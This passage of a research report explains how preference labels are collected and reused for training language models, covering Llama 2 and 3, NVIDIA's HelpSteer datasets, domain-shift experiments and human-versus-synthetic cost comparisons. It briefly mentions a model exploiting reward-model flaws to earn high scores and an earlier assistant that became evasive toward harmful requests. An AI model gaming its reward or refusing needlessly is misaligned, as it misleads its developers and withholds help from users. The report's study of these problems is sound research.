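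On-policy labels address this because they come from people comparing the stronger model's answers. If training on those labels moves the scores to 2.0 for the correct answer and 0.5 for the wrong one, the probability of the correct choice rises to 0.82. Lambert notes that in practice, answers from the same family of models usually count as on-policy.

Strong answers are also harder to rank because they are often close in quality. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 percent of the pairs where they rated one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7 percent where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. The share of these near-ties grew as Llama 2-Chat improved. Even so, more data was still improving the reward models' accuracy when Meta had used all it had collected.

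Meta also tested two public reward models on its helpfulness pairs. SteamSHP-XL had matched people's choices on 75.7 percent of pairs in a Stanford dataset drawn from online forums, but it matched them on only 52.8 percent of Meta's pairs, barely better than guessing. The reward model from the volunteer project Open Assistant reached 53.8 percent, and Meta's own reached 63.2 percent. Both public models were built on much smaller language models, so the difference in labels probably explains only part of the gap.

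Meta nevertheless kept the public datasets it had used to train its first reward models. Together they held about 1.5 million comparisons, including 13,333 from WebGPT. The researchers saw no sign that these older labels did harm after Meta collected its own. They thought the variety might even make it harder for Llama 2-Chat to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

The third version of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained only on answers sampled from the second, became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from earlier versions back to the training data. The reward model had already selected these answers, so reusing them required no new human judgments.

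### Llama 3: six rounds and a different procedure for each skill

For Llama 3, Meta went through six rounds of post-training and collected new preference labels in each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained the reward model on all the labels available at the time. For DPO, it mostly used the latest batches, because their answers were closer to what the model in training would write. A label from the first round could therefore help train every later reward model, even after Meta had stopped using it for DPO.

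Meta bought more preference pairs than it trained on, keeping only those in which the annotator had rated one answer better or significantly better than the other. Annotators could also edit the answer they preferred, which produced a ranking of three answers from one prompt.

General English accounted for 82 percent of the comparisons, coding for 6.9 percent, reasoning and tools for 5.9 percent, and other languages for 5.2 percent. The paper doesn't give the total number of comparisons. The shares also don't show how differently Meta handled each skill.

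| Skill | Main source of new training data | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Over 2.7 million model-written examples | Judging answers from a specialised coding model |
| Other languages | Converted datasets, translated reasoning problems and selected model answers | Prompts and annotations from linguists and native speakers |
| Long documents | Questions and summaries written by earlier Llama 3 models | Very little |
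| Tool use | Model-written examples for the basics | Comparing or correcting individual messages |
| Factuality | Questions, grades and refusals written by Llama 3 | A limited set of labels on sensitive topics |

For code, Meta first trained a specialised model on a trillion tokens, over 85 percent of them code, partly so that annotators would have better answers to judge. It did the same for other languages, with a data mix that was 90 percent multilingual. Training these models added a set-up cost that the price of a label doesn't include.

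The researchers thought intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed Llama 3's coding problems, but generating examples was cheaper and didn't depend on the annotators' expertise. Training the largest model on its own solutions didn't help and sometimes made it worse, so the team began checking the solutions by running the code and feeding any errors back to the model. Llama 3 got about 20 percent of the solutions wrong at first and then corrected them.

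Training the model to handle long documents took hardly any human annotation. The researchers considered it largely impractical to have people read and annotate such long texts, so they relied mainly on model-written examples, which worked best when they made up 0.1 percent of the fine-tuning mix. They then ran DPO with the usual preference labels on short texts and found that this didn't hurt performance on long ones, so they didn't need new preference labels for long documents.

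Tool use needed much more annotation. A label on a whole conversation wouldn't show whether the model had made a bad search or misread a good result, so annotators compared two possible messages at each step, or edited one if both had major problems. Meta first trained the model on generated examples so that annotators would have less to correct. The labelling procedure also changed during the model's development. As the model improved, Meta moved annotators from single exchanges to full conversations, and then to tasks with several steps and data analysis.

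For factuality, Meta used Llama 3 to generate questions about passages from its pre-training data, answer each question several times, and grade the answers against the passage. If the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, the model generated a refusal to use as the training example. This method depends on the passage being correct, so Meta also collected human labels for sensitive topics where the pre-training text often contained contradictions or errors.

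### HelpSteer: scores, comparisons and specialists

NVIDIA published its labels, so other researchers could reuse them. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) set out to fill gaps in the Open Assistant dataset, which was weak on tasks such as summarising a text or extracting facts from it. They suspected that the volunteers who built it found the long texts in such tasks unappealing. They also had reservations about using labels from GPT-4, partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output to develop competing models.

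About 200 annotators in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 10,459 prompts, and 37,120 scored answers passed the quality checks. Scoring four answers takes four judgments, whereas comparing every pair would take six, and the difference grows with the number of answers. Separate scores can also show whether annotators simply favoured longer answers. Helpfulness correlated at 0.85 with correctness but only 0.26 with verbosity.

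The next release, *HelpSteer2* (2024), kept the 0-to-4 scale. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes it as having 10,679 prompts on about 1,000 topics, with two answers to each. Later in 2024, NVIDIA added 9,125 direct comparisons to the scores, called HelpSteer2-Preference. Three to five people judged each pair, and the prompts excluded code and languages other than English.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) filled those gaps. Its 40,476 new pairs include 18,638 general ones, 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 8,857 on code, and 8,063 in 13 languages other than English. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the English-language subsets, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied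 the multilingual annotators. More than 6,400 people took part. At three to five judgments per pair, the published data represent about 121,000 to 202,000 judgments.

NVIDIA had to adapt its earlier guidelines for code and multilingual annotation. Code annotators checked whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Multilingual annotators penalised answers in the wrong language. The guidelines suggested taking off two points for answering a Chinese prompt in English and four for answering it in Japanese.

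The guidelines also required annotators to check whether an answer was out of date as of July 2024. The example given was the number of times Spain had won the European football championship, which rose from three to four that month. A label that correctly accepted "three" in June would have been wrong by August.

| Release | Size | Type of label | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, 2023 | 37,120 answers | Five scores per answer | More tasks based on a reference text |
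| HelpSteer2, 2024 | 10,679 prompts, two answers each | Five scores per answer | A new set of prompts and answers |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | 9,125 pairs | Direction and strength of preference | Direct comparisons |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 pairs | Direction and strength of preference | STEM specialists, code and 13 more languages |

NVIDIA measured high agreement between annotators, but only after filtering their judgments. For each pair of answers, it kept only the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. On the remaining data, weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference and 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. It was about 0.90 for each of the English-language subsets and 0.857 for the multilingual one. Because of the filtering, these figures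 can't be compared with the much lower ones that Banerjee and colleagues got from unfiltered labels. The original HelpSteer paper reports a kappa of 0.383, but that comes from 12 volunteers ranking the answers of finished models and doesn't measure agreement on the dataset's scores.

### What old labels are still worth

People still use HelpSteer data, although Meta's experience suggests that preference labels go out of date quickly. Two later preference datasets, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, include data from HelpSteer2. *Steerable Pluralism* turned HelpSteer2 into a test of whether a model can adapt to different priorities, and Banerjee and colleagues used HelpSteer3 as training data in their 2026 cost comparison.

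The 2023 HelpSteer scores are still in use. *ORBIT* (2026) compares methods of steering a model by changing its internal activity while it writes. One of them was trained on the HelpSteer scores, though the paper's own method used only the questions.

Researchers will use free data even when newer labels would work better, so continued use doesn't show how much performance they lose by reusing old labels. NVIDIA's 2025 tests give a better idea. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, on different sets of labels and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

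| Labels used for training | Pairs in the set | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, general only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| HelpSteer3, STEM only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, general, STEM and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
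| HelpSteer3, all | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The reward model trained on the older labels scored 5.1 percentage points below the best HelpSteer3 result on each benchmark, but those best results came from different subsets, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. The full HelpSteer3 set is more than four times as large as the older one, and the model trained on it scored only 1.2 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.3 higher on JudgeBench.

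The general subset is the closest comparison between old and new labels for similar work. It has newer prompts and twice as many pairs as HelpSteer2-Preference, but performed about the same. The two sets came out only five months apart, so this doesn't show whether labels stay useful for several years.

The code labels were little help on coding problems. A reward model trained only on them scored 54.8 percent on JudgeBench's coding section, the same as one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which excluded code. Wang and colleagues think this is because the benchmark counts only whether the code is correct, while their annotators also considered comments and style.

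Old labels may also become more useful when a better language model is trained on them. The Llama 3.1 reward model that NVIDIA released with HelpSteer2-Preference scored 70.7 percent on RM-Bench. Training Llama 3.3 on HelpSteer2-Preference raised the score to 77.3 percent without new labels. Other training details may have contributed, but the gain is larger than the one from switching to the full HelpSteer3 set.

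Reward models are meant to improve language models, so NVIDIA also used several of them to train Llama 3.3 with reinforcement learning. It tested the resulting models on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and WildBench, which covers a wider range of requests.

| Reward model used | Arena Hard | WildBench overall | WildBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before this training | 62.4 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
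| Earlier NVIDIA model, from HelpSteer2-Preference | 80.7 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
| HelpSteer3, general, STEM and code | 87.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 69.8 | 55.5 | 54.7 |

The older reward model produced about three-quarters of the best improvement on Arena Hard. On WildBench, it was 4.4 points behind the best new reward model in coding, but within 1.4 points in each of the other four categories and slightly ahead in two of them. Reuse therefore lowered scores most in coding, which the older labels didn't cover. However, the runs also differed in their prompts, which came from each reward model's own training set, so the run with the newer reward model also trained Llama 3.3 on coding prompts.

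The multilingual reward model scored highest on RM-Bench but improved the language model the least. A developer who chose labels by that benchmark alone would have bought the wrong ones for training the language model.

These results also complicate the case for on-policy labels. Seventeen models, none of them a Llama model, wrote the answers in HelpSteer3, but the labels helped improve Llama 3.3 considerably. NVIDIA didn't compare them with labels on Llama 3.3's own answers, which might have worked better. Lambert cites 2025 research that found on-policy data particularly important for effective RLHF, compared with popular datasets that pool answers from many models.

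It is hard to check how developers handle this now. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and their collection methods. In the Llama and HelpSteer records, several things also change at once, including the prompts, the annotators and the amount of data, so measuring how well labels carry over to a new domain requires a more controlled experiment.

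## An experiment on moving preference labels to a new domain

In January 2026, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras of the University of Sheffield ran a more controlled test, reported in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained language models on preference labels from a source domain and tested them in a target domain, for which they used no human preference labels.

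For summaries, the source was Reddit posts and the target was news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For questions, the source was the Reddit forum AskEngineers and the target was AskCulinary, a similar forum about cooking. The researchers later added a safety test, in which the source was labels on requests about cybercrime and the target was requests involving violence and physical harm.

They used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The standard recipe was supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers followed by one of five kinds of preference training:

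- DPO, which trains on preference pairs directly
- KTO, which needs only a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each answer, so the answers don't have to come in pairs
- ORPO, which combines imitating the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one, and needs no frozen copy of the model
- PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, which relies on a reward model
- GRPO, which also relies on a reward model, but samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average

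OpenAI's GPT-5-nano then compared each model's answers with answers written by people. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the model's answer won. The gap is the source win rate minus the target win rate, so a negative gap means the model did better in the domain without labels.

### Reddit labels and news summaries

These are the win rates for models trained only on Reddit data.

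| Training | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | Gap | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | 41.78 | 39.14 | 2.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 43.09 | 39.04 | 4.05 |
| Then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 40.74 | 41.70 | −0.96 |
| Then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 40.88 | 39.64 | 1.24 |
| Then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 67.27 | 54.00 | 13.27 |
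| Then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 48.21 | 41.70 | 6.51 |
| Then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 51.10 | 42.80 | 8.30 |

Llama had a gap of 29 points before any training and almost 32 points after DPO, so most of the later gap can't be attributed to the Reddit labels. It is therefore weaker evidence for buying news labels than its size suggests. When the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to DPO, the gap was 46.88 points.

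Those labels also helped with news. DPO raised Llama's win rate by 30 points on Reddit and 22 points on news, compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. KTO, PPO and GRPO raised the news win rate by 15 to 24 points, and only ORPO did not raise it.

A small or negative gap isn't always a good sign. PPO gave Llama its best news result in the table but lowered its Reddit win rate by 15 points from its level after supervised fine-tuning. OLMo's gap after DPO was close to zero because the training barely changed the model in either domain.

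A developer can improve these results without buying more preference labels if the target domain already has suitable text. The news articles came with journalist-written highlights. The researchers mixed these into the supervised fine-tuning data, then ran DPO on the same Reddit labels as before. The news win rate rose to 68.50 percent for Llama and 66.90 percent for OLMo.

The change is most striking for OLMo. The Reddit labels added less than three points to its news result after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit alone, but 26.5 points after fine-tuning on both Reddit and news text. A developer who had tried only the first recipe might have concluded that the Reddit labels were useless for news and paid for new ones.

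The order of training mattered too. Llama reached 56.40 percent on news when fine-tuned on news and then on Reddit, but only 35.22 percent in the reverse order. Karouzos and colleagues think the model benefits from learning the style of the target domain first.

### Engineering labels and cooking questions

The gaps between the two question-answering forums were much smaller.

| Training | Llama: engineering | Llama: cooking | Gap | OLMo: engineering | OLMo: cooking | Gap |
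|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.59 | 61.37 | −6.78 | 60.67 | 57.34 | 3.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.74 | 60.08 | 0.66 | 61.30 | 64.35 | −3.05 |
| Then DPO | 60.73 | 61.45 | −0.72 | 60.25 | 57.53 | 2.72 |
| Then KTO | 61.03 | 58.95 | 2.08 | 62.70 | 58.55 | 4.15 |
| Then ORPO | 54.14 | 58.34 | −4.20 | 53.34 | 48.08 | 5.26 |
| Then PPO | 55.10 | 58.05 | −2.95 | 60.98 | 58.15 | 2.83 |
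| Then GRPO | 54.89 | 62.00 | −7.11 | 61.45 | 58.30 | 3.15 |

The researchers suggest that people value clear and direct answers on both forums, whereas news summaries have conventions that Reddit summaries lack. Two domains can differ in subject and still share most of what makes an answer good, so a new domain does not always need new labels. Even for news summaries, the Reddit labels were very useful.

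The forum results are weaker evidence for reusing labels than the small gaps suggest, because the engineering labels helped little even on engineering questions. Llama's win rate on those questions didn't change after DPO. OLMo's win rate on cooking questions fell by about six points or more with every kind of preference training. These runs show neither that cooking needs its own labels nor that engineering labels are useful for it.

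The judge, GPT-5-nano, may also have missed some of the difference between the forums. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. Untrained Llama's answer was about flavouring the gravy. After DPO on engineering labels, its answer was about how the vegetables soak up fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups. GPT-5-nano often rated such answers as helpful. When the researchers later prompted GPT-5-nano to judge as a culinary expert and penalise technical jargon, the trained model's win rate dropped from 61.45 to 57.62 percent.

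The researchers also checked the judge against volunteers on 60 pairs from each forum. Individual volunteers agreed with the judge between 62 and 80 percent of the time. That is about as often as they agreed with one another, which was 69 percent of the time on engineering and 77 percent on cooking. Agreement among the volunteers was weak, however, with a kappa of 0.25 on engineering and 0.30 on cooking. The researchers did not run this check on the summaries.

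### Cybercrime labels and violent requests

The safety test measured the percentage of answers that an OpenAI moderation model classified as safe. Before training, Llama scored 38.4 percent on cybercrime and 32.9 percent on violence, so it complied with most harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning on the cybercrime data, the models scored only 39 to 42 percent on violence. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime labels did no better, at 39.5 percent.

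When the researchers applied KTO directly to OLMo, without supervised fine-tuning, the model's score on violence rose from 48.22 to 76.49 percent. DPO applied the same way raised it to 58.12 percent. The cybercrime labels did contain useful information about violent requests, but most of the methods failed to extract it.

### Pseudo-labelling

The best results came from pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model, called the teacher, makes the training data for a smaller one. This method needs no human preference labels in the target domain. Karouzos and colleagues had the teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write three answers to each target prompt. They marked all three as preferred and the original human-written answer as rejected.

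For a news article, the "winning" summary was therefore always the teacher's and the "losing" one was the journalist's. No person or model compared the two, so the label reflects an assumption that the teacher writes better summaries than the journalists did.

The table compares news results from pseudo-labelling with those from the Reddit labels.

| Training | Llama: news | OLMo: news |
|---|---|---|
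| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit labels | 58.09 | 41.70 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on both, then DPO on Reddit labels | 68.50 | 66.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries | 83.37 | 70.54 |
| The same, then DPO on pseudo-labels | 78.50 | 72.26 |

Pseudo-labelling beat the best use of the Reddit labels by about 15 points for Llama and 5 for OLMo. On cooking questions, it raised Llama from around 60 percent with the engineering labels to around 76 percent. In the safety test, it brought Llama above 95 percent on violence with every method except PPO. That score measures only safety, so a model that refused everything would also do very well on it.

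The preference pairs added little. Llama did better after only imitating the teacher's summaries than when DPO followed, and OLMo gained less than two points from DPO. DPO did serious harm in the safety test, where OLMo scored 95.64 percent on violence after imitating the teacher and 63.14 percent after DPO on the pseudo-labels. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the teacher's writing, and much less from labeling it as better than another response.

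The full news set had 287,000 examples. Llama reached 83.68 percent after supervised fine-tuning on 10 percent of the pseudo-labelled data, slightly more than after fine-tuning on all of it.

The researchers later tested whether Llama had improved because the teacher was good or because the examples were about news. They had the same teacher write summaries of Reddit posts and trained Llama on those. Llama's win rate on news was then 44.15 percent, compared with 36.07 percent after training on human-written Reddit summaries and 83.37 percent after training on the teacher's news summaries. The domain of the examples therefore mattered much more than who wrote them.

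These win rates probably overstate the improvement readers would notice. In a check on 200 news pairs, GPT-5-nano chose the teacher's summary over the journalist's 96.5 percent of the time. The same judge then scored the finished models against journalists' summaries, so a model that copied the teacher's style was almost bound to do well. The experiment did not test whether people preferred the new summaries.

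Pseudo-labelling also doesn't remove human work entirely. The teacher is a post-trained model, and Meta bought preference labels for its Llama 3 family over several rounds. The method needs prompts from the new domain and a teacher that is already good at the task, so developers can't use it to train a skill that no available model has.

### Less varied answers

Models trained on pseudo-labels also became repetitive. The researchers had each version of Llama summarise 500 prompts 16 times and measured how much the 16 summaries differed. One measure counts distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length. Another compares meaning and is zero when all 16 summaries mean the same thing.

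After supervised fine-tuning on Reddit, Llama scored 0.86 for variety in wording and 0.46 for variety in meaning. After supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries, it scored 0.51 and 0.07. Some of this drop is harmless, since 16 summaries of the same article should have much the same meaning, but the drop in variety of wording is harder to justify.

Summaries of different articles also began to sound alike. Llama summarised pieces about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football with the same opening, "The article discusses", followed by what the author argued or described. This template appeared in about 10 percent of summaries after pseudo-labelling, but in only about 0.2 percent of the journalists' summaries. The teacher used it 10.5 percent of the time, so Llama had matched the teacher's rate almost exactly. The judge could not detect the repetition because it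 was shown only one summary at a time.

GRPO kept more of the variety. With pseudo-labels, it scored 0.25 for variety in meaning and still had a news win rate of 80.19 percent. A developer who cares about style may find the extra variety worth losing three points of win rate.

### Reward models on unfamiliar datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), Le, Cao and colleagues studied reward models rather than the finished language models judged in the Sheffield study. They trained a small reward model on half of a preference dataset and had it label the other half. A larger model then learned only from those labels. This setup, known as weak-to-strong training, is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems whose work they can't fully check.

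The researchers used small models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and large models with 8 billion, all from the Llama and Qwen families. They used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic's helpfulness data and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness. They trained on one dataset at a time, then tested the larger model on unseen pairs from that dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category.

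The next table shows how many percentage points more accurate the larger Llama model was than the small one at picking the preferred answer. ANCHOR is the researchers' own training method.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 3.57 |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic | 1.46 | 8.19 |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 4.80 | 7.93 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | 3.13 | 3.39 |
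| Anthropic | HelpSteer3 | 4.59 | 2.08 |
| Anthropic | UltraFeedback | 4.98 | 5.61 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 2.32 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 5.79 | 6.01 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic | 0.60 | 4.41 |

With ordinary training, the larger model's gain over the small one on the familiar dataset was a poor predictor of its gain on other datasets. The larger model trained on UltraFeedback improved on the small one by almost six points on HelpSteer3 but hardly at all on Anthropic's data. But across both model families and both categories, the larger model did worse than the small one on only one of 24 tests with an unfamiliar dataset, by 0.04 points.

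Outperforming the small model on unfamiliar datasets is a low standard, since those datasets were unfamiliar to the small model too. Le and colleagues therefore also compared the larger models with a ceiling based on the datasets' original labels. With ordinary training, the larger models fell short of this ceiling by an average of 1.01 points on the familiar dataset and 6.37 points on unfamiliar ones. The researchers attribute 1.15 of those 6.37 points to the small model's imperfect labels. The other 5.2 points remained even when the larger model learned from the training dataset's original labels.

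Switching datasets reduced accuracy more than four times as much as using a weaker labeller did. This fits the Sheffield result that examples from the right domain mattered more than a better teacher. A shortfall of five points is a reason to collect some labels in a new domain, but the old labels are still useful.

ANCHOR tries to reduce the shortfall by keeping a frozen copy of the larger model and penalising the version in training when its internal representation of an answer drifts too far from the copy's:

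loss = preference loss + λ × drift

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that a model trained on one dataset may lose general knowledge that would have helped with others. ANCHOR was the best method, or tied for best, in 41 of 60 comparisons, and added about 14 percent to training time in one representative run. It reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points, so most of the problem remained. The larger Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR was even 2.61 points worse than the small one on Anthropic's data.

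The datasets differ in prompts, answers, annotators and guidelines, so the study can't show which difference caused the loss. Not all of the original labels are human, since UltraFeedback's came from a language model.

Both studies moved labels between versions of the same skill. Good summaries of Reddit posts and of news articles have a lot in common, and so do refusals to help with hacking and with violence. Moving labels to citing sources is a bigger change, and neither study tested a change of that kind. Neither study trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may transfer what they learn more easily.

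Karouzos and colleagues also never trained on human preference labels from a target domain, although the cooking data included some, so their results don't show how much a new annotation campaign would have helped.

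## Human and model labels compared at equal cost

In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues at Georgia Tech compared models trained on human-labelled data with models trained on data made entirely by language models, with an equal budget for each kind of data. The Sheffield results don't show what a developer would get from each for the same money. The experiment follows earlier work on AI feedback, in which a model supplies the preference labels.

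### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm, partly to avoid collecting new labels each time the objective changed. Crowdworkers on an earlier project had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so that project's model became evasive. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain English instead of paying for another round of labels.

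A model answered harmful requests, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers and had it produce two answers to each harmful prompt. A model picked the answer that better fitted a principle, and these choices became the labels for harmlessness. Labels for helpfulness still came from people.

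Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. But the researchers had told them to choose the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless, while the older labels had rewarded evasiveness. The comparison therefore changed both the source of the labels and the definition of a good answer.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison at Google. They had PaLM 2 relabel pairs that people had already labelled, then trained models on each set of labels. Human evaluators preferred both kinds of model to one with only supervised fine-tuning. For summaries, the win rate was 73 percent with human labels and 71 percent with AI labels. For helpful dialogue, it was 64 and 63 percent. On harmful requests, evaluators rated 76 percent of answers harmless when the model was trained on human labels and 88 percent when it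 was trained on AI labels.

The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human labels on summaries 78 percent of the time, about as often as people had agreed with one another. The smallest model agreed only 62.7 percent of the time. It often chose by position, picking the same position again in 56 percent of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries. To counter this, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

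They also tried having a small model score answers during reinforcement learning, with no stored labels and no reward model. This avoids the problem of labels becoming outdated as the model trains. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from supervised fine-tuning 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent when the same model had labelled pairs in advance.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. But they trained on equal numbers of each, so their results don't show what happens when a developer spends the savings on more data.

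### The Georgia Tech design

Banerjee and colleagues trained the base models Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each dataset, they ran supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs. They repeated every run with a different random sample of the data.

The main human dataset for helpfulness was the general part of HelpSteer3. For summarization, it was OpenAI's TL;DR dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers also tested the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which comes from Reddit comments.

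Models produced every part of the synthetic data. An 8-billion-parameter model received a short description of a fictional person and wrote a conversation or a Reddit post as that person might. It then wrote two candidate answers or summaries. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair 32 times, varying the order of the two candidates, and the majority vote became the label. On average, about 92 percent of the votes on a pair of answers and 88 percent on a pair of summaries agreed with the majority, which shows that the larger model was consistent but not that its labels were correct.

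The experiment therefore compares whole datasets, including the prompts and answers, whereas the Google study changed only the labels.

The win rates below come from another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The references were answers that people had preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data and in TL;DR.

### What a dollar buys

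The price of human labels comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers, at an estimated cost of at least $60,000. Dividing $60,000 by the 38,961 conversations reported in the paper gives $1.54 each, and dividing it by the roughly 45,000 in the public release gives $1.33. Banerjee and colleagues used $1.30 per example.

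The synthetic price is calculated from token counts. At commercial rates, writing the helpfulness conversations and answers cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67, which comes to $0.0102 for each of the 105,128 usable pairs. The summaries cost $0.0194 per pair because the judge's inputs and explanations were longer. A human example therefore cost about 130 times as much as a synthetic one for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summarization.

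Almost all the cost of the synthetic data came from judging, mostly because each pair received 32 votes. With one vote per pair, a helpfulness example would have cost about a twentieth of a cent, but position bias would have affected the labels more.

The next table shows roughly how many examples each budget buys at these prices.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic summaries |
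|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $200 | 153 | 19,600 | 10,300 |
| $300 | 230 | 29,400 | 15,500 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers added the $13,000 budget for human data because 769 examples is very little to train on. They didn't buy $13,000 worth of synthetic data, which would have been well over a million conversations.

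### Early gains from synthetic data, late gains from human data

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Llama and Qwen then levelled off. Olmo's win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at $1,000, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. The researchers suggest that extra examples from the same small generator and the same judge add less and less new information, and that continued training on them can do harm.

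Training on HelpSteer3, the human-labeled data, barely changed the models' performance at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Results were still improving as more human data was added, so buying more might have extended its lead.

On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 0.59 with $13,000 of human data, compared with 0.72 for the best synthetic result. About $200 buys as many synthetic summaries as $13,000 buys human-labelled ones, and most of the synthetic improvement came within the first $100. By this measure, the synthetic data was more useful per example as well as cheaper.

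### Why a small pilot could mislead

Qwen could already summarise before this training. Its results with human-labelled summaries show how a small purchase can make a model worse.

| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 153 | $200 | 0.23 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 307 | $400 | 0.21 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
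| 8,000 | $10,400 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

The first $300 halved the win rate. It took $7,800 to return to the starting rate, and the next $7,800 raised it by 11 points. The final increase from 10,000 to 12,000 examples added one point, which could easily be chance on a test of this size.

Banerjee and colleagues think that a small training set damaged Qwen's existing ability to summarise, and that improving it took more data. Llama and Olmo could barely summarise to begin with, so there was little ability to damage. A developer who tried 230 examples on Qwen might have concluded that the labels were harmful, when the problem was partly that there were too few. The training settings may also have contributed, since the researchers used the same ones for every budget.

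### Mixed budgets and a poor human dataset

The researchers also divided $13,000 between human and synthetic examples. Synthetic examples are so cheap that even a small share of the money buys many of them. Spending 95 percent of the budget on human examples buys 9,500 of them, and the remaining 5 percent buys about 63,700 synthetic conversations. The two counts are close only when 99 percent of the money goes to human examples.

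Mixtures of human and synthetic data, in splits from 95/5 to 99/1, generally did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's summarization win rate was between 0.52 and 0.56 with every mixture, below both the purely human and purely synthetic results. Qwen came closest to an exception on helpfulness, where some individual runs slightly beat the best result from human data, but no mixture did so on average.

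Lee and colleagues had found a similar result with equal numbers of labels. Adding AI labels to the human ones gave a 71 percent win rate over supervised fine-tuning, while human labels alone gave 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Both studies trained on a simple combination of human and model labels, without selecting the examples that most needed a person. The results therefore provide little evidence about pipelines in which people check or correct only a model's doubtful labels.

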